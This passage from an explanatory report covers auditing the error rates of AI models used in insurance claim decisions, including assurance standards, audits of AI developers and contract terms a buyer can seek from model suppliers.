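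Buyers should also read the scope of a certificate. A vendor's certificate may cover the team that develops its models but not the insurer's prompts, policy documents or intake software. Certificates usually last three years, with a shorter check at least once a calendar year, and the vendor may replace its model several times during those three years.

The insurer could make its own certificate more informative by writing output audits into its management system. If its procedures required auditors to read 3,000 randomly chosen decisions every quarter, the certifier could check that they had done so and that managers had acted on the results, and a skipped quarter would count against the insurer. The certificate would then be some evidence that the audits took place, though the error rate would still come from the audits themselves.

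### Limited and reasonable assurance

An assurance engagement can cover the error rate itself. ISAE 3000, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, is the main international standard for engagements on subjects other than past financial statements. Under it, an independent practitioner, usually an accountant, evaluates a subject against stated criteria and writes a report for the people who will rely on it. The standard does not limit the subject to procedures.

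An assurance engagement can provide either reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion, for example that the insurer has fairly stated its error rate. For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work, accepts a higher risk of a wrong conclusion, and reports only that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the statement was materially wrong.

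Limited assurance would be weak evidence about the agreed set. Suppose the insurer states that no more than 0.1% of its agreed decisions are wrong, when the true figure is 0.48%. A practitioner who interviewed managers, compared monthly totals and read 150 decisions would have a 49% chance of finding no errors, in which case they could truthfully report that nothing had come to their attention to contradict the insurer's statement.

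The assurance standard also doesn't define reasonable assurance as a fixed percentage, such as 95% confidence, or set a sample size. The insurer and the practitioner should therefore agree on the criteria and the precision they need before work starts. If the criteria required only that both model reviewers had accepted a decision, the practitioner could give a clean opinion on an error rate of zero even if some decisions were wrong, so a useful engagement needs the sort of reference standard described earlier.

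An error rate can be well measured and receive a clean opinion but still be high. If the insurer reports 14 wrong decisions in a sample of 3,000 and gives the correct interval of 0.28% to 0.78%, the practitioner can confirm that the report is fair. The board still has to decide whether an error rate in that range is acceptable.

The Auditor General of Ontario obtained reasonable assurance, which is a high level of assurance, under a related Canadian standard. She concluded that the ministry responsible for AI in the public service did not have consistently effective processes and procedures. Her conclusion concerns the ministry's processes and cannot be used to estimate how many of the scribes' notes were wrong.

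| Document | What the outside party examines | Does it give an error rate for released outputs? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The organisation's management system for AI | No |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report, a common security report | A supplier's controls over a period | No |
| ISAE 3000 report on release controls | The controls named in the engagement | No |
| ISAE 3000 report on a stated error rate | The sample, the reference standard and the calculation | Yes, for the stated period |

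An ISAE 3000 report on the error rate would cost much more than the others because someone has to do the 3,000 hours of reading. The practitioner could rely partly on the work of the insurer's internal auditors, after checking their independence and deciding some of the claims again. But if the internal auditors had used the reviewers' model to summarise the files, relying on their work would bring the model's errors into the assurance report.

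### Outside audits of AI developers

Some companies that build the models have also promised outside audits under a White House accord of September 2026. Their auditors will examine the companies themselves, while output auditors examine organisations that use the models.

A developer's auditor might check whether the developer tests its models properly before release, or whether it could stop an agent that broke into another company's systems. An insurer can't check either from a sample of claims. But the auditor won't normally have the insurer's policy wording or its customers' medical records, so they can't tell whether the insurer should have paid for the knee scan.

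A developer's audit could still help the insurer choose its reviewers, especially if the auditors published how models made mistakes and which models shared training data. The insurer would then have to measure the joint miss rate on its own claims. The accord could not substitute for this measurement, because the developer's audit would not cover those claims.

### Contract terms for an output audit

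The terms below are inferred from the preceding sections and do not appear in this form in any of the texts described above. They assume an organisation buys both its drafting model and its model reviewers from suppliers.

1. **Records.** For every output, the supplier will give the buyer the documents the models read, the draft, each reviewer's verdict and score, the release rule, and the versions of the models and their instructions. The buyer may check these records against the payments and letters that went out.
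2. **Retention.** The supplier will keep its records for as long as anyone can challenge the output, or hand them to the buyer before deleting them.
3. **Sampling.** The buyer's auditors may choose any released outputs, at random or by risk. The supplier will not learn which ones they have chosen until they have decided what the right outputs were.
4. **Independence.** The buyer may appoint an outside auditor, who must protect confidential information. The supplier may point out factual mistakes in the report, but may not approve it, delay it or stop the buyer from showing it to a regulator.
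5. **Changes.** The supplier will announce every change to a model or its instructions at least 30 days ahead, including changes that it considers improvements. If an urgent security fix cannot wait, it will give notice the same day.
6. **Old versions.** The supplier will keep each replaced version available for six months, so that the auditors can investigate errors it made.
7. **Errors.** When an audit finds an error, the supplier will help to explain the cause within two business days and to list similar outputs within ten. The buyer may return any type of output to human review until a new sample shows that the fault has gone.
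8. **Cost.** The buyer will set the audit budget. If the supplier caused a fault, it will pay for deciding the affected cases again, but it may not reduce the size of the audit.

The deadlines in the seventh term come from Medicare's audit timetable and may be too short for a fault inside a model. The sixth term is probably the hardest to obtain, because running old models costs money and suppliers retire them for all their customers at once. If a supplier refuses, the buyer can rerun a random sample of recent cases several times before the retirement date and keep the results. These will show how much the old model's answers varied, though they won't explain every later finding.

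The buyer should be careful about linking payment to the audit result. Suppose the insurer penalises its supplier whenever more than 0.5% of the sampled decisions are wrong. If the true rate is 0.48%, which is within the limit, a sample of 3,000 would still trigger the penalty about 37% of the time by chance. It would be fairer to apply the penalty only if the whole 95% interval lies above the limit. To protect customers, the insurer should still act when the top of the interval is too high, even if it can't yet blame the supplier.

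A bonus for fewer flagged drafts would do more harm, because a supplier could earn it by making the reviewers more lenient. Vought tells agencies that use incentives to consider carefully whether the measures match the results they want. For model reviewers, the measures should include both the errors people find in drafts the reviewers agreed on and the number of correct drafts staff have to read.

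Small organisations may get few of these terms. Zava recommends the GSA clause to private buyers as a template but warns them not to assume that they have the government's bargaining power. Even without its supplier's agreement, a small hospital can save each input and output as they pass through its own systems, record the model name and date, and have somebody independent read a random sample of the letters it sends. If it can negotiate only one further right, notice of every model change is probably the most useful, because the hospital may have no other way to learn that the model it audited has changed.
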